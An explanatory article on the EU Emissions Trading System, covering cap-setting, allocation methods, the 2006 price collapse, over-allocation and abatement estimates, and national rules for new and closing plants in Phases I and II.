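# The EU Emissions Trading System: how allowances were reset between periods and how newcomers were admitted

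## How an emissions cap works and what is fixed anew for each trading period

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is a market in permits to emit greenhouse gases. It started in 2005 with power stations and heavy industry; aviation and shipping joined later. It covers around 40% of the European Union's emissions, according to *Q&A*, a guide by Dwyer (2026) on the climate news site Carbon Brief. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway take part alongside the 27 EU countries.

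An allowance is a permit to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect. The cap is the total number of allowances that the authorities issue for a year or a longer trading period. A plant may emit any amount, provided its operator hands over one allowance for every tonne. Operators may buy and sell allowances among themselves, so trade determines how emissions are divided among plants.

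The system has no end date but runs in multi-year trading periods, as Delbeke (2009), then a senior European Commission official, told the US Senate in *Auctioning under Cap and Trade*. The four periods so far are Phase I (2005–2007), Phase II (2008–2012), Phase III (2013–2020) and Phase IV (2021–2030). For each one, governments and legislators have reconsidered the size of the cap, how allowances are handed out and the terms for new plants, but the yearly routine has changed much less.

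### The yearly cycle

A plant needs a greenhouse gas permit from its national authority before it can operate. The permit obliges the operator to monitor and report emissions and cover them with allowances. It is not itself an allowance and sets no quantity of emissions. The authority must also approve a monitoring plan in advance, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*.

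The directive in force, as consolidated by the European Union (2024), sets the dates. For emissions in 2025, a plant entitled to free allowances receives them by 30 June 2025. By 31 March 2026 an accredited verifier must have checked the operator's emissions report for 2025 and found it satisfactory; the figure in the report is the plant's verified emissions. An operator that misses this deadline cannot transfer allowances until its report has been found satisfactory. By 30 September 2026 the operator must surrender allowances equal to the verified emissions, which the authority then cancels.

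An operator that surrenders too few allowances pays a fine of €100 for each missing tonne, an amount that now rises with inflation, and the authorities publish the operator's name. Ireland's environmental regulator, the EPA, warns operators that they must still surrender the missing allowances after paying. If the fine replaced this obligation, nobody would pay more than the fine for an allowance, and the system would in effect sell unlimited permits at that price. Because the obligation remains, excess emissions in one year reduce the supply of allowances for the next.

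The European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003) originally set dates earlier in the year, with free allowances due by 28 February and surrender by 30 April. The penalty in Phase I was only €40 a tonne. Under both timetables, a plant receives its free allowances for the current year before it has to surrender allowances for the previous year, so it can cover a shortfall by borrowing from the new allowances. *Over-Allocation or Abatement* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006) cites an analysis by the Italian registry, which found that Italian plants emitted 43.3 million tonnes more than their allowances covered in the first year of trading and met 7.8 million tonnes of that by borrowing. Plants cannot borrow from the next trading period, so an allowance issued in 2031 will not be valid for emissions in 2030.

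### Two plants and one price

Two hypothetical plants, A and B, would each emit 100,000 tonnes a year if emitting cost nothing. The authorities issue 160,000 allowances and give 80,000 to each plant, so the two together must cut 40,000 tonnes. At A, the first tonne costs almost nothing to cut, and the cost of cutting the next tonne rises by €1 for every further thousand tonnes cut. At B, it rises by €3.

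Without trade, each plant cuts 20,000 tonnes. The last tonne costs A €20 and B €60, and the total bill is €200,000 for A and €600,000 for B. With trade, B's operator gains by buying an allowance at any price below €60, and A's operator gains by selling at any price above €20. A therefore cuts more than its own grant requires and B cuts less, until the last tonne costs the same at both. Write *a* and *b* for the two cuts in thousands of tonnes:

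- equal cost of the last tonne: *a* = 3*b*
- the cap: *a* + *b* = 40

The solution is *a* = 30 and *b* = 10, at a price of €30. A emits 70,000 tonnes and sells 10,000 allowances to B, which emits 90,000 tonnes. The cuts now cost €600,000 in total instead of €800,000. After B pays A €300,000 for the allowances, A is better off by €50,000 and B by €150,000 than without trade.

It is the total that sets this price. With 180,000 allowances the plants need to cut only 20,000 tonnes, and the same sums give €15. With 120,000 the price is €60. With 200,000 or more nobody has to cut anything and an allowance is worth nothing, unless its owner can keep it for a tighter year. The division between the plants, by contrast, drops out. If A receives 100,000 allowances and B 60,000, A still emits 70,000 tonnes, B still emits 90,000 and the price is still €30. A simply has 20,000 more allowances to sell,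 worth €600,000. (This assumes that trading is cheap and that neither plant can dictate the price.)

The price of allowances depends on demand as much as on supply. Suppose B loses customers and would emit only 80,000 tonnes even without the system. The cap of 160,000 now requires a cut of 20,000 tonnes instead of 40,000, and the price halves with no change in the rules. Ellerman and Buchner point out that traders always know the cap but learn total emissions only when the verified figures are published. The release of the first such figures, in April 2006, lowered the price from €29.20 to €13.35 within a week.

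In the example, A ends the year with 10,000 allowances it does not need, although its grant was 20% below what it would otherwise have emitted. As Ellerman and Buchner argue, comparing one plant's allowances with its emissions cannot show whether a surplus came from an over-generous grant or a real cut in emissions.

### Selling allowances and giving them away

An authority that gives allowances away needs a rule for how many each plant gets. According to Climate Policy Info Hub, an explanatory website, Phase I allowances were usually based on a plant's past emissions, a method known as grandfathering. Its drawback is that it gives more allowances to the dirtier of two plants with the same output. For example, two plants might each make 100,000 tonnes of the same product a year, with the older one emitting 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product and the newer one 0.7. The older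 plant would then get 90,000 allowances and the newer one 70,000.

A benchmark removes that advantage by giving every plant in the EU that makes a product the same number of allowances per unit. This number is based on the most efficient plants. With a benchmark of 0.7, each plant in the example receives 70,000 allowances, and the older one must cut its emissions or buy 20,000 more.

In an auction, the authority sells the allowances and the bids set the price. If A and B had received no free allowances, A would have bought 70,000 and B 90,000. Emissions and the €30 price would have been the same as before, but €4.8 million would have gone to the public purse. Dwyer reports actual auction revenue of about €43 billion for 2025. Around 57% of allowances now go to auction and 43% go to companies free of charge. Electricity generators, with narrow exceptions, are not entitled to free allowances.

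### Fixed grants and conditional grants

Free allowances preserve the incentive to cut emissions if the grant is fixed. Plant A holds 80,000 allowances however much it emits, and it can sell any it does not use. Emitting another tonne therefore costs it €30 in lost sales, exactly what it would pay if it had to buy the allowance. The fixed grant makes the plant's owner richer but does not change the decision about how much to emit.

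This argument fails when the size of a firm's grant depends on what the firm does. Neuhoff, Keats Martínez and Sato (2006), in *Allocation, incentives and distortions*, trace the problem to the use of separate trading periods. Negotiators set the overall budget one period at a time, so they must also set the grants one period at a time. A power company that expects its present behaviour to count in the next round has a reason to change that behaviour now. If each tonne emitted today brings half an allowance later, and the allowance price stays at €30, the real cost of emitting a tonne is about €15, so the company won't make cuts that cost more than that. Total emissions need not rise, because the cap still binds, but the allowance price must rise until someone else makes the missing cuts at a higher cost.

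A grant that follows output, by contrast, removes most of the incentive to make less of the product. At the older works above, one more tonne of product means 0.9 tonnes of emissions, which cost €27 at an allowance price of €30. If that tonne also brings 0.7 free allowances, worth €21, the net cost is €6. The operator still saves the full €30 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it removes from the process, but the carbon price gives customers little reason to use less steel or cement.

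Rules on closing and opening plants affect whether companies keep old plants running and build new ones. Suppose an old plant loses €1 million a year, counting the cost of every allowance it uses, and has a grant of 80,000 allowances worth €2.4 million. The owner will close the plant if the grant continues after closure, but will keep it open if closure forfeits the grant, because staying open then leaves the owner €1.4 million better off than closing. Free allowances for new plants similarly encourage investment. *New Entrant Allocation in the Nordic Energy Sectors* compares what two hypothetical energy plants would have received in different countries under the rules of Phases I and II, and finds that the yearly value of the grant was comparable to the fixed investment costs of a new plant. Ellerman (2008), in *New entrant and closure provisions*, concludes that the main effect of both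 provisions is that companies keep or build too much capacity, which lowers the price of the product and raises output.

There is still a serious case for attaching conditions to free allowances. The official purpose of free allocation is to prevent carbon leakage, the move of production to countries with looser climate rules. A fixed grant does little to prevent this, because a company could close its European plant, sell the allowances every year and produce elsewhere. Only a grant that depends on producing in Europe gives the company a reason to stay. An economist interested in cutting emissions at least cost may see such conditions as distortions, but for a government worried about its steelworks they are close to the purpose of free allocation. The present directive largely reflects this reasoning. A plant that has ceased operating gets no free allowances, and a plant's grant changes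 when its output, averaged over two years, moves by more than 15% from the level first used to calculate the grant.

### What each period settles

Six matters come up at each reset.

- The cap. In Phases I and II each member state wrote a national allocation plan with its own total, which the Commission could reject within three months, and the cap was the sum of the plans. Since 2013 EU law has set one total for the whole system, with a yearly decline.
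- The division among states. This once followed from the national plans. It now concerns the right to auction. States share out 90% of the allowances that they auction among themselves according to their verified emissions in 2005 or the average for 2005–2007, whichever is higher; the other 10% goes to certain states in the name of solidarity and growth.
- The division among plants. The European Union's original directive required states to give away at least 95% of allowances in Phase I and 90% in Phase II, and left them to choose the formula. Common rules have replaced those choices.
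- Newcomers and leavers. The 2003 text told states to take account of new entrants' need for allowances, without saying how many or on what terms. There is now a common reserve.
- Outside credits. These are certificates for emission cuts made outside the system, which companies could surrender in place of allowances in Phases II and III. They loosen the cap. The UK National Audit Office's *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme* (2012) includes a calculation that full use of the Phase II limits would have allowed emissions 7% above their 2005 level.
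- Carrying allowances over, or banking. Phase I allowances lost their value at the end of 2007, whereas those issued since 2013 are valid indefinitely. Where banking is possible, today's price also reflects what traders expect an allowance to be worth years ahead.

The table sets out the four phases. Its Phase I prices come from Ellerman and Buchner's market data and the European Commission's history of the system, which is also the source for Phase II. Dwyer reports that the price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80, which implies a starting price of roughly €8.

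| Phase | Years | Who set the cap | Main allocation method | Approximate price per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2005–2007 | Member states, subject to Commission approval | Almost all free, mostly by past emissions | About €29 in April 2006, zero in 2007 |
| II | 2008–2012 | Member states, subject to Commission approval | About 90% free, some auctions | Under heavy downward pressure from a surplus |
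| III | 2013–2020 | EU law, one cap | Auction as the default, benchmarks for the free part | About €8 in 2017, then rising |
| IV | 2021–2030 | EU law, one cap | About 57% auction, benchmarks for the free part | Above €80 in 2021 |

The phases are less sharply divided than the table suggests. In Phase IV the authorities recalculate free allocations every five years, and legislators changed the cap's rate of decline starting in 2024, three years into the phase. The number of allowances reaching the market in a given year can also be below the cap, because since 2019 the Market Stability Reserve has withheld some from auction whenever the surplus is large.

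## 2003–2007: National allocation plans and the price collapse of 2006

The European Union adopted the emissions trading directive in October 2003 and gave governments until 31 March 2004 to submit their first national allocation plans, each with its own total of allowances for 2005–2007. If the Commission rejected a plan, or part of one, the government could go ahead only with amendments that the Commission accepted.

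Eleven criteria governed the plans, and the first was the most important for the total. It required the total to lie on a path towards the state's target under the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that limited industrialised countries' emissions in 2008–2012. Under EU rules, the total also had to "not be more than is likely to be needed". Neither requirement specified a number. A Kyoto target covered the whole economy, including cars and homes, so a government could be generous to industry and promise to make up the difference in other sectors. Estimates of what plants were likely to need depended on forecasts.

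### How governments arrived at their totals

Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman (2006), in *The Allocation of European Union Allowances*, drew on accounts from ten member states and found that the lack of data on individual plants was perhaps the biggest problem. Governments had good national inventories, but had calculated them from aggregate energy use. They also lacked the legal power to demand plant-level figures, so they relied heavily on what companies volunteered. Where a government already held figures for some plants, the companies' submissions could differ by as much as 20%. Germany wanted to base allocations on 1990 emissions but gave up because nobody could reconstruct reliable plant records for that year. Of the ten states, only Denmark, which already had its own carbon dioxide trading scheme, escaped the problem.

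A company's submission was also its claim to allowances, so the company had a reason to resolve any doubt in favour of higher emissions. Ellerman and Buchner warn against overstating this. Officials compared the submissions with other information, and companies did not want competitors' inflated claims to succeed. But there was little time for verification, and no government had a verified baseline.

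Governments used past emissions only as a starting point. None wanted its total to differ much from what plants would emit in 2005–2007, so each needed projections. Industry took part in negotiating them, and companies within a sector argued that their products would grow at different rates. The UK began with 14 sectors and ended with 52. Projections still imposed some discipline, because a credible forecast for a sector was lower than the total its companies requested.

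Setting total allowances close to forecast emissions leaves little room for error. Suppose a government expects its plants to emit 100 million tonnes and issues 98 million allowances. If growth is slower than expected and the plants would have emitted only 95 million tonnes anyway, there is a surplus of 3 million allowances instead of the intended cut of 2 million tonnes. Errors of this size were especially likely in eastern Europe, where whole economies were restructuring.

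Governments also had little to gain from being strict on their own. If a state that issued 100 million allowances a year in a market of 2 billion issued another 10 million, they would be worth €200 million to its companies at a price of €20. The total supply would grow by only 0.5%, and the effect on the price would be spread over the whole market. If every government reasons this way, the cap rises by 10% and may no longer limit emissions.

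The outcome in the ten states fits this account. Denmark's Kyoto target was about 26% below its recent emissions, while Poland's and Hungary's were about 40% above theirs. The totals for plants in the trading system varied far less, from 10% below recent emissions, in the UK, to 13% above. Buchner and colleagues found no relation between a state's total and its distance from its Kyoto target. Governments that faced a large gap planned to buy credits abroad. Within their totals, most governments gave industry roughly what it expected to need and left any shortage to electricity generators.

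### What the Commission cut

Buchner and colleagues called the Commission the "enforcer of scarcity". *Commission Decisions of 7 July 2004 concerning national allocation plans* (2004) describes how the Commission assessed the first eight plans. The Commission compared each government's projected growth for the trading sectors with growth in the whole economy. If the trading sectors were projected to grow faster, it asked why, since services were taking a rising share of most economies. It also checked whether governments that counted on buying credits had passed laws, signed contracts or set money aside. Ireland planned to buy credits for 18.5 million tonnes and had done none of these. On 6 July, the day before the decision, Ireland promised to set up a purchasing programme and put money in its 2005 budget. The Commission approved the plan with that promise and a lower total.

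Such checks were much more likely to expose an implausible growth rate than an inflated baseline, because the Commission had to work with data of uneven quality from the governments themselves.

The largest cuts came the following year. In March, the European Commission (2005) cut 141.3 million allowances, or 16.5%, from Poland's plan. In May, it accepted Italy's plan after the government agreed to give up 23 million a year, or 9%. Mondo Visione's *Emissions Trading* (2005), a reprint of the Commission's announcement that it had approved the last plan, reports that the Commission had demanded cuts in 14 of the 25 plans. These cuts came to more than 290 million allowances, about 4% of what governments had proposed, and Poland and Italy accounted for some 210 million of them. The approved total was 6.57 billion allowances for about 11,400 plants. The last approval came on 20 June 2005, almost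 six months into the trading period.

The UK, by contrast, asked to raise its total from 736 million to 756 million allowances after the Commission had approved the lower figure. Agence Europe's *Unconditional green light to Czech Republic's national plan on emission quotas* (2005) reports that the Commission refused in April 2005 and that the UK announced a court case. The dispute lasted until February 2006, according to the International Energy Agency's *UK National Allocation Plan 2005*.

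The Commission also struck "ex-post adjustments" from 13 plans. These rules would have let a government change a plant's grant during the trading period. Germany, for instance, wanted the power to take back allowances from plants that ran well below their expected output. The Commission objected that companies would not invest in cutting emissions unless they were certain of their allowances. This was a good reason, but it meant that governments could not correct an overly generous grant until the next period.

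### The first verified figures

Trading therefore began with a known cap but no reliable measure of the emissions under it. On 21 April 2006 the trade newsletter *Carbon Market Europe* ran a guest editorial headlined "CO2 price still too low". On Monday, 24 April, an allowance for immediate delivery closed at €29.20.

On Tuesday 25 April 2006 the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7% and 15% less than their allowances covered, and the allowance price fell by about 10%. Over the next three days France and the Belgian region of Wallonia reported similar surpluses, and Spain reported a smaller shortage than traders had expected. On Friday 28 April the price closed at €13.35, down 54% in four days. The Commission published the plant-level data on 15 May, after which the price stayed near €15 until late September. It then slipped again and fell towards zero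 in 2007.

The total number of allowances had been public since mid-2005, so the news must have been about emissions. Ellerman and Buchner offer two explanations. Traders may have overestimated what plants would emit in a year of rising output, adverse weather and expensive natural gas, or they may have underestimated how far plant managers would cut emissions once emitting had a price. Either mistake would make allowances look scarcer than they were, so the fall in price does not show which one traders made.

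Ellerman and Buchner's figures for 2005 cover 23 of the 25 member states. Traders call a plant or country "long" if it has more allowances than emissions and "short" if it has fewer.

| State | Allowances issued to plants (millions) | Verified emissions (million tonnes) | Difference, as % of allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | +51.1 |
| Denmark | 37.3 | 26.5 | +29.0 |
| Finland | 44.7 | 33.1 | +25.9 |
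| Poland | 235.6 | 205.4 | +12.8 |
| France | 150.4 | 131.3 | +12.7 |
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | +4.2 |
| Italy | 215.8 | 225.3 | −4.4 |
| Spain | 172.1 | 182.9 | −6.3 |
| Ireland | 19.2 | 22.4 | −16.4 |
| UK | 206.0 | 242.5 | −17.7 |
| All 23 states | 2,087.9 | 2,006.6 | +3.9 |

Even after the Commission's cut, Poland had more allowances than its plants needed to cover their emissions. Its original plan would have given it about 286 million allowances a year, nearly 40% more than its plants emitted. The UK, which had fought for 20 million more allowances over three years, was short by 36 million in the first year alone.

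Power stations were short of allowances by about 3% overall, while the steel, paper and ceramics industries each had a surplus of more than 15%, broadly as expected from how governments had divided their totals. The overall surplus of 3.9% excludes allowances that governments were still holding for new plants, auctions and other purposes. Including these, the surplus for 2005 was about 8%.

### Why a surplus does not prove over-allocation

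Many observers took the 3.9% as proof that governments had issued too many allowances. But as Ellerman and Buchner point out, a surplus can come from real cuts in emissions, in a whole system as at a single plant. It is the sum of two parts:

surplus = (allowances − emissions without the system) + (emissions without the system − verified emissions)

The first part, if positive, is over-allocation. The second is abatement, the cut in emissions that the system caused. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what plants would have emitted without the system. If they would have emitted 2,014 million tonnes in 2005, the surplus of 81 million consists of 74 million excess allowances and 7 million tonnes of abatement. If they would have emitted 2,150 million tonnes, governments issued 62 million allowances too few to cover them, and abatement of 143 million tonnes produced the same surplus.

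Ellerman and Buchner define over-allocation as issuing more allowances than plants would have emitted without the system. They distinguish this from a cap that forces some cuts but fewer than someone wanted. For example, someone who wanted a 5% cut might describe a cap that required only 2% as over-allocated by 3%. Ellerman and Buchner's definition seems right, since otherwise the amount of over-allocation would depend on how ambitious the speaker would like the policy to be.

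The spread of surpluses and shortages within a country helps show where over-allocation was likely. If some plants can cut emissions cheaply and others can't, the country should have both long plants, which have surplus allowances, and short plants, which have too few. If nearly every plant is long, a generous allocation is the more likely explanation. The "net ratio" divides a country's net surplus by the combined surpluses of its long plants. Lithuania, where only three plants were short, has a ratio of 1.0. Germany, with 1,239 long plants and 605 short ones, has a ratio of about 0.45. For a country that is short overall, the ratio uses shortages instead and is negative, as with the UK's −0.72.

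They put the threshold for suspicion at 0.6, while conceding that any threshold is a judgement. Eleven states with 71% of all allowances fall below it. The other, suspect states held 29%, and their plants needed allowances equal to about 24% of the EU total to cover their emissions. The remaining 5%, or about 100 million allowances, is the possible over-allocation in 2005. That figure assumes that the suspect states achieved no abatement and had no unusual luck. The Commission's cuts came to almost the same amount per year, so without them the excess might have been twice as large.

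The ratio can mislead. In Denmark, almost all plants were long and the ratio is 0.99, but the government had issued 40% of its three-year allocation in the first year. If it had issued a third, the surplus would have been less than 5 million allowances instead of nearly 11 million. Danish emissions also vary with rainfall in Norway and Sweden, according to Buchner and colleagues, because Denmark exports coal-fired electricity to its neighbours when their hydropower runs low. A wet year can leave most Danish power stations with spare allowances, even if the allocation was strict.

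### Estimating how much plants cut

To estimate abatement, Ellerman and Buchner had to estimate what emissions would have been without the trading system. They began with the baseline emissions figures that governments had collected for their allocation plans. These figures mostly covered the years around 2002 and totalled 2,078 million tonnes. Verified emissions in 2005 were 3.4% lower.

Output had grown by about 2% a year. Emissions normally grow more slowly than output, because an economy tends to emit less carbon dioxide per unit of output over time. But this improvement had slowed from 2.7% a year in 1995–2000 to 0.8% in 2000–2004. Ellerman and Buchner concluded that emissions would have risen by between 1% and 2% a year without the system, reaching 2,140 to 2,210 million tonnes in 2005. Verified emissions were about 130 to 200 million tonnes lower, which implies abatement of that amount.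 A country-by-country calculation gave 144 million tonnes, or 6.7%.

The baseline is the weak point because it comes from the same company submissions that governments used to set the grants. Any exaggeration in them appears as abatement that never happened. Ellerman and Buchner calculated that the abatement would disappear if the exaggeration were about 5% in the 15 older member states and 12% in the eight eastern ones, and they thought both figures unlikely. Smaller errors still matter, since each percentage point of exaggeration removes about 21 million tonnes from the estimate. They suggested that half of the 144 million tonnes was "not unreasonable" but admitted that this was arbitrary, and settled on a range of 50 to 200 million.

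Even at the lower end, abatement would account for more than half of the surplus. Plants probably made some cuts, since companies were paying a substantial price for carbon dioxide and output was rising, but the size of the cuts is much less certain. In a later version of the paper, Ellerman and Buchner added data for 2006 and found emissions about 3% below the allowances issued over the two years.

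Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, estimated what emissions would have been in all three years without the ETS. They used historical data on industrial emissions and a dynamic panel model, which follows many countries over time and predicts each year's emissions partly from those of the year before. They then compared the predictions with each member state's allowances and verified emissions. Anderson and Di Maria (2011) published a revised paper under the same title, with very different results. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

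| Totals for 2005–2007, in millions of allowances or tonnes | 2009 version | 2011 version |
|---|---|---|
| Over-allocation | 376 | 280 |
| Abatement | 107 | 247 |
| Emissions above the counterfactual | 119 | 73 |
| Net effect on emissions | +12 | −174 |

In the 2009 conference paper by Anderson and colleagues, the system slightly raised emissions, while in the 2011 version it lowered them by about 3%. The 2011 figures deserve more weight because they appeared in an academic journal, whereas the archived conference version is labelled "not peer reviewed". But neither figure can be very secure, because the revision changed the result by as much as the effect that researchers are trying to measure.

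Both versions report what the researchers call emissions inflation, meaning emissions higher than they would have been without the system. The researchers suggest that it was caused by uncertainty about future rules, which would fit Neuhoff and colleagues' argument about companies that expect present emissions to count towards the next grant. Prediction error could also explain the result. Even if the system changed nothing, some countries would emit more than the model predicted and others less, so adding up the two groups separately would produce both "inflation" and "abatement". This error affects the net figure less.

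Per year, the 2011 estimates come to about 93 million excess allowances and 58 million tonnes of net abatement, reasonably close to what Ellerman and Buchner found for 2005. Given a counterfactual, either method can divide the surplus between the size of the grant and the change in emissions. Neither can distinguish a deliberately generous grant from an honest forecast that proved too high, because both leave plants with more allowances than they would have needed. With either method, it is also hard to separate the effect of the allowance price from other changes after 2004 that the counterfactual misses, such as a mild winter or a shift in fuel prices. That requires a comparison with similar plants outside the system, which later researchers could make with plant-level data.

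## 2005–2012: Free allowances for new plants and closing plants under national rules

The 2003 directive left governments to decide what a new plant would receive and what would happen to a closed plant's allowances. All 25 governments set aside free allowances for new plants, and most stopped issuing allowances to a plant once it closed. In American trading systems for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, by contrast, Ellerman notes that new plants generally had to buy their allowances and the owners of closed plants kept theirs.

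### What a new plant received

These set-asides, called new entrants' reserves, were small compared with the grants to existing plants. Judging by the two figures for the 2005 surplus, all the allowances governments still held, including those for auction, were only about 4% of the total.

*The Ten-Year Rule* (Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues, 2005) compared the first national plans and found that they usually distributed reserves first come, first served. A few governments, including Poland's and Italy's, planned to buy more allowances on the market if their reserves ran out. Elsewhere, a plant that applied after the reserve ran out would have to buy its own allowances, even if an identical plant had received a full free allocation a few months earlier.

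Governments usually calculated the grant by multiplying an emission rate by expected output. Sweden and Poland used a forecast for each plant, which gave companies a reason to exaggerate. Denmark, Finland, Austria and Italy used the plant's capacity and standard running hours. But Denmark and Finland assumed different hours, although their power systems are closely connected.

Denmark's plan gave a new power station 1,710 allowances a year for each megawatt of capacity, about what an efficient gas plant needs to run for 5,000 hours. At €20 an allowance, that is worth €34,200. Ellerman assumes that such a plant costs €600 per kilowatt to build and that interest and depreciation come to 15% a year. This works out at €90,000 per megawatt, of which the grant would cover 38%. (Ellerman gives the yearly charge as €75,000 and the share as almost half, which does not follow from those assumptions.)

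The table combines details from Åhman and colleagues and from Neuhoff and colleagues.

| State | Grant to a new power plant | Allowances after closure |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | More for coal than for gas | Lost from the following year, unless moved to a replacement plant |
| Poland | More for coal than for gas | Lost, unless moved to a replacement plant |
| Netherlands | One emission rate, close to that of a gas plant | Kept for the rest of the trading period |
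| Sweden | Only for plants that produce both heat and power | Kept for the rest of the trading period |
| Finland | Capacity times standard running hours | Lost, with no transfer |

### How grants affected the choice between coal and gas

A coal plant emits about 0.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity, and a gas plant about 0.35. At €20 an allowance, the carbon cost per MWh is €15 for coal and €7 for gas, an €8 advantage for gas. Suppose that, before carbon costs, electricity costs €33 per MWh from a new coal plant and €38 from a new gas plant.

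| Cost to the investor, € per MWh | New coal plant | New gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Before carbon costs | 33 | 38 |
| With carbon costs and no free allowances | 48 | 45 |
| Each plant receives all the allowances it needs | 33 | 38 |
| Both plants receive 0.35 allowances per MWh | 41 | 38 |

An investor who has to buy allowances builds the gas plant. If each plant receives all the allowances it needs for free, gas loses its €8 advantage and the investor builds the coal plant. If both plants receive the same number of free allowances, their costs fall by the same amount and gas remains cheaper.

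As Ellerman points out, the grant is fixed once the plant receives it, so the operator still has the full incentive to cut emissions. The grant instead distorts the decision to build a coal plant, which may run for decades.

If new plants run at 60% of capacity, as Neuhoff and colleagues assume, an 800-megawatt coal plant would receive about 1.7 million more allowances a year, worth €34 million, than a gas plant of the same size. Germany guaranteed free allowances to a completely new plant for up to 14 years.

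Under the EU cap, more coal plants in one country would raise the allowance price rather than total emissions. Neuhoff and colleagues add that electricity prices would also rise.

Whether fuel-specific grants lead to more coal plants depends heavily on fuel prices. Neuhoff and colleagues simulated the British electricity system with the allowance price held at €20. At their standard gas price, uniform and fuel-specific grants to new plants gave identical results, because companies built no new coal plants under either. Without a closure rule, emissions in 2005–2017 averaged 170 million tonnes a year. With a higher gas price and grants that did not shrink over time, coal became the preferred choice and emissions rose to 241 million tonnes. That was more than the 226 million in a run with no carbon price, but that run used the lower gas price, so the higher gas price must account for some of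 the difference.

Companies did build coal plants in Germany. Pahle, Fan and Schill (2011), in *How Emission Certificate Allocations Distort Fossil Investments*, describe a "dash for coal" and report wide agreement that profits from free allowances played an important role. They also note that it had several possible causes, and that earlier estimates of the distortion came from rough calculations and stylised models. The example above is also simplified. If coal power cost €27 before carbon costs instead of €33, an investor would choose coal even without free allowances. The number of new coal plants therefore cannot show how many were built because of free allowances.

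### Why owners kept old plants open

The German plan called allowances for a closed plant a "closure bonus" and argued that they would leave fewer for other plants. Many people would also find it unfair to keep giving allowances to a company that no longer needed them, especially if its plant would have closed anyway. Governments also had jobs and tax revenue to protect. Even in Sweden and the Netherlands, owners of closed plants could count on keeping their allowances only until the end of the trading period, so Åhman and colleagues suspect the difference from other states was small in practice.

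Germany treated a plant as closed if its emissions fell below 10% of their past average. It also planned to reduce the grant of any plant whose emissions fell below 60% of that average, in proportion to the fall in its use. Suppose an old coal plant used to emit 1 million tonnes a year and receives 1 million allowances a year, worth €20 million. It loses €10 on every MWh it generates, counting the value of the allowances it uses. To keep the full grant it must emit 600,000 tonnes, which means generating 800,000 MWh at a loss of €8 million. The owner is €12 million a year better off than if the plant closed.

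If the plant emitted 590,000 tonnes, it would receive only about 590,000 allowances, so the owner has a strong reason to keep emissions just above the threshold. Åhman and colleagues add that, if strictly applied, the rule would also penalise a plant that cut its emissions by switching from coal to biomass.

In Neuhoff and colleagues' simulation, owners retired 7.1 gigawatts of British plants by 2015 if the government auctioned all allowances, but only 2.5 gigawatts if closing a plant meant losing its free allowances. With no carbon price, they retired 0.4 gigawatts. The closure rule cancelled about two-thirds of the carbon price's effect on retirements. Its effect on emissions was much smaller, because a plant can stay open without running all the time. Emissions averaged 187 million tonnes a year under the rule and 178 million with auctions.

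Closure rules can even keep open a plant that would have closed without the trading system. Ellerman shows that this may happen when an ageing plant's output has fallen so far that its free allowances exceed its emissions.

### Moving allowances to a replacement plant

Germany's transfer rule let an owner who closed a plant move its allowances to a new German plant making comparable products. Austria, Italy and Poland had similar rules. According to Åhman and colleagues, the new plant had to open within three months of the closure, or up to two years in special circumstances. Ellerman gives the limit as 18 months before or after the closure. Germany could guarantee the transferred allowances for up to 18 years, four years longer than for a new plant that received no transfer.

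A new plant that took over an old plant's allowances gave up its claim on the reserve, so the owner gained less than the number of transferred allowances suggests. Suppose an old plant receives 500,000 allowances a year and a new plant of the same capacity would receive 300,000 from the reserve. Without the transfer rule, an owner who closes the old plant loses 500,000 allowances, worth €10 million a year at €20 each. With the rule, the owner moves the 500,000 to the new plant but gives up the 300,000, so closing costs €6 million. Ellerman concludes that the rule makes closure more attractive but does not remove the incentive to keep old plants open.

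An owner who replaced a plant with a smaller one could transfer only a proportionate share of the old plant's allowances. If the new plant was larger, the owner could claim allowances from the reserve for the extra capacity.

### The governments' case

A fixed grant of free allowances makes an existing plant's owner richer without lowering the cost of emitting, so a new plant that buys its allowances has no disadvantage in running costs. This weakens the argument that equal treatment required free allowances for new plants because existing plants received them. Åhman and colleagues accept that the owner's extra wealth may make it easier to raise capital. But existing utilities start most new power projects, according to Neuhoff and colleagues, so free allowances for new plants would do little for outsiders.

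The case for giving new plants free allowances is stronger when governments withdraw allowances from plants that close. Such a closure rule subsidizes old plants for staying open, and free allowances for new plants offset some of that subsidy. In the British simulation, adding them to a closure rule lowered average emissions from 187 to 180 million tonnes, close to the 178 million with auctions. But owners retired only 3.7 gigawatts of old plants, against 10.6 gigawatts with auctions. Emissions fell largely because companies built new plants while keeping the old ones, which is an expensive way to reach almost the same emissions as with auctions.

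Åhman and colleagues show how badly decisions can be distorted when closing plants lose their allowances and new plants receive them free. They use simulated average costs for American power plants and an allowance price of €18. When the cost of emissions is included, wind is cheapest at €41 per MWh, followed by existing gas at €42, new gas at €46 and existing coal at €48. If old plants lose their allowances on closure and new fossil plants receive all they need, the costs that matter to the investor are €28 for existing coal, €32 for existing gas, €39 for new gas and €41 for wind. Wind and existing coal have swapped places. Giving wind the same grant as new gas would lower its cost to €34, still above existing coal. To preserve the original order, governments would have to give and withdraw the same number of allowances per MWh at every plant, whatever its fuel.

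Governments also competed for investment. A government that gave new plants no free allowances could lose the plants, along with their jobs and taxes, to a neighbour that offered some. Each government therefore had a good reason to offer them, but when every government does, none gains an advantage, and the excess capacity and any bias towards coal remain. Åhman and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma and argue for common EU rules.

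The argument for giving new plants free allowances is stronger for products that European plants sell in competition with producers outside the trading system. Ellerman expects grants to new industrial plants to raise Europe's share of world output, which is much of what governments wanted. The grants also increase demand for allowances, so other European companies must cut their emissions more. The argument largely fails for electricity, because nearly all competitors are inside the system.

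### The ten-year rule

Åhman and colleagues thought it would be most efficient to let owners keep their allowances after closing a plant, which would remove the best reason for giving any to new plants. But they recognised that governments wanted both provisions and that permanent grants to closed plants would look unfair. They proposed a compromise in which each year's grant would depend on what a plant had done ten years earlier.

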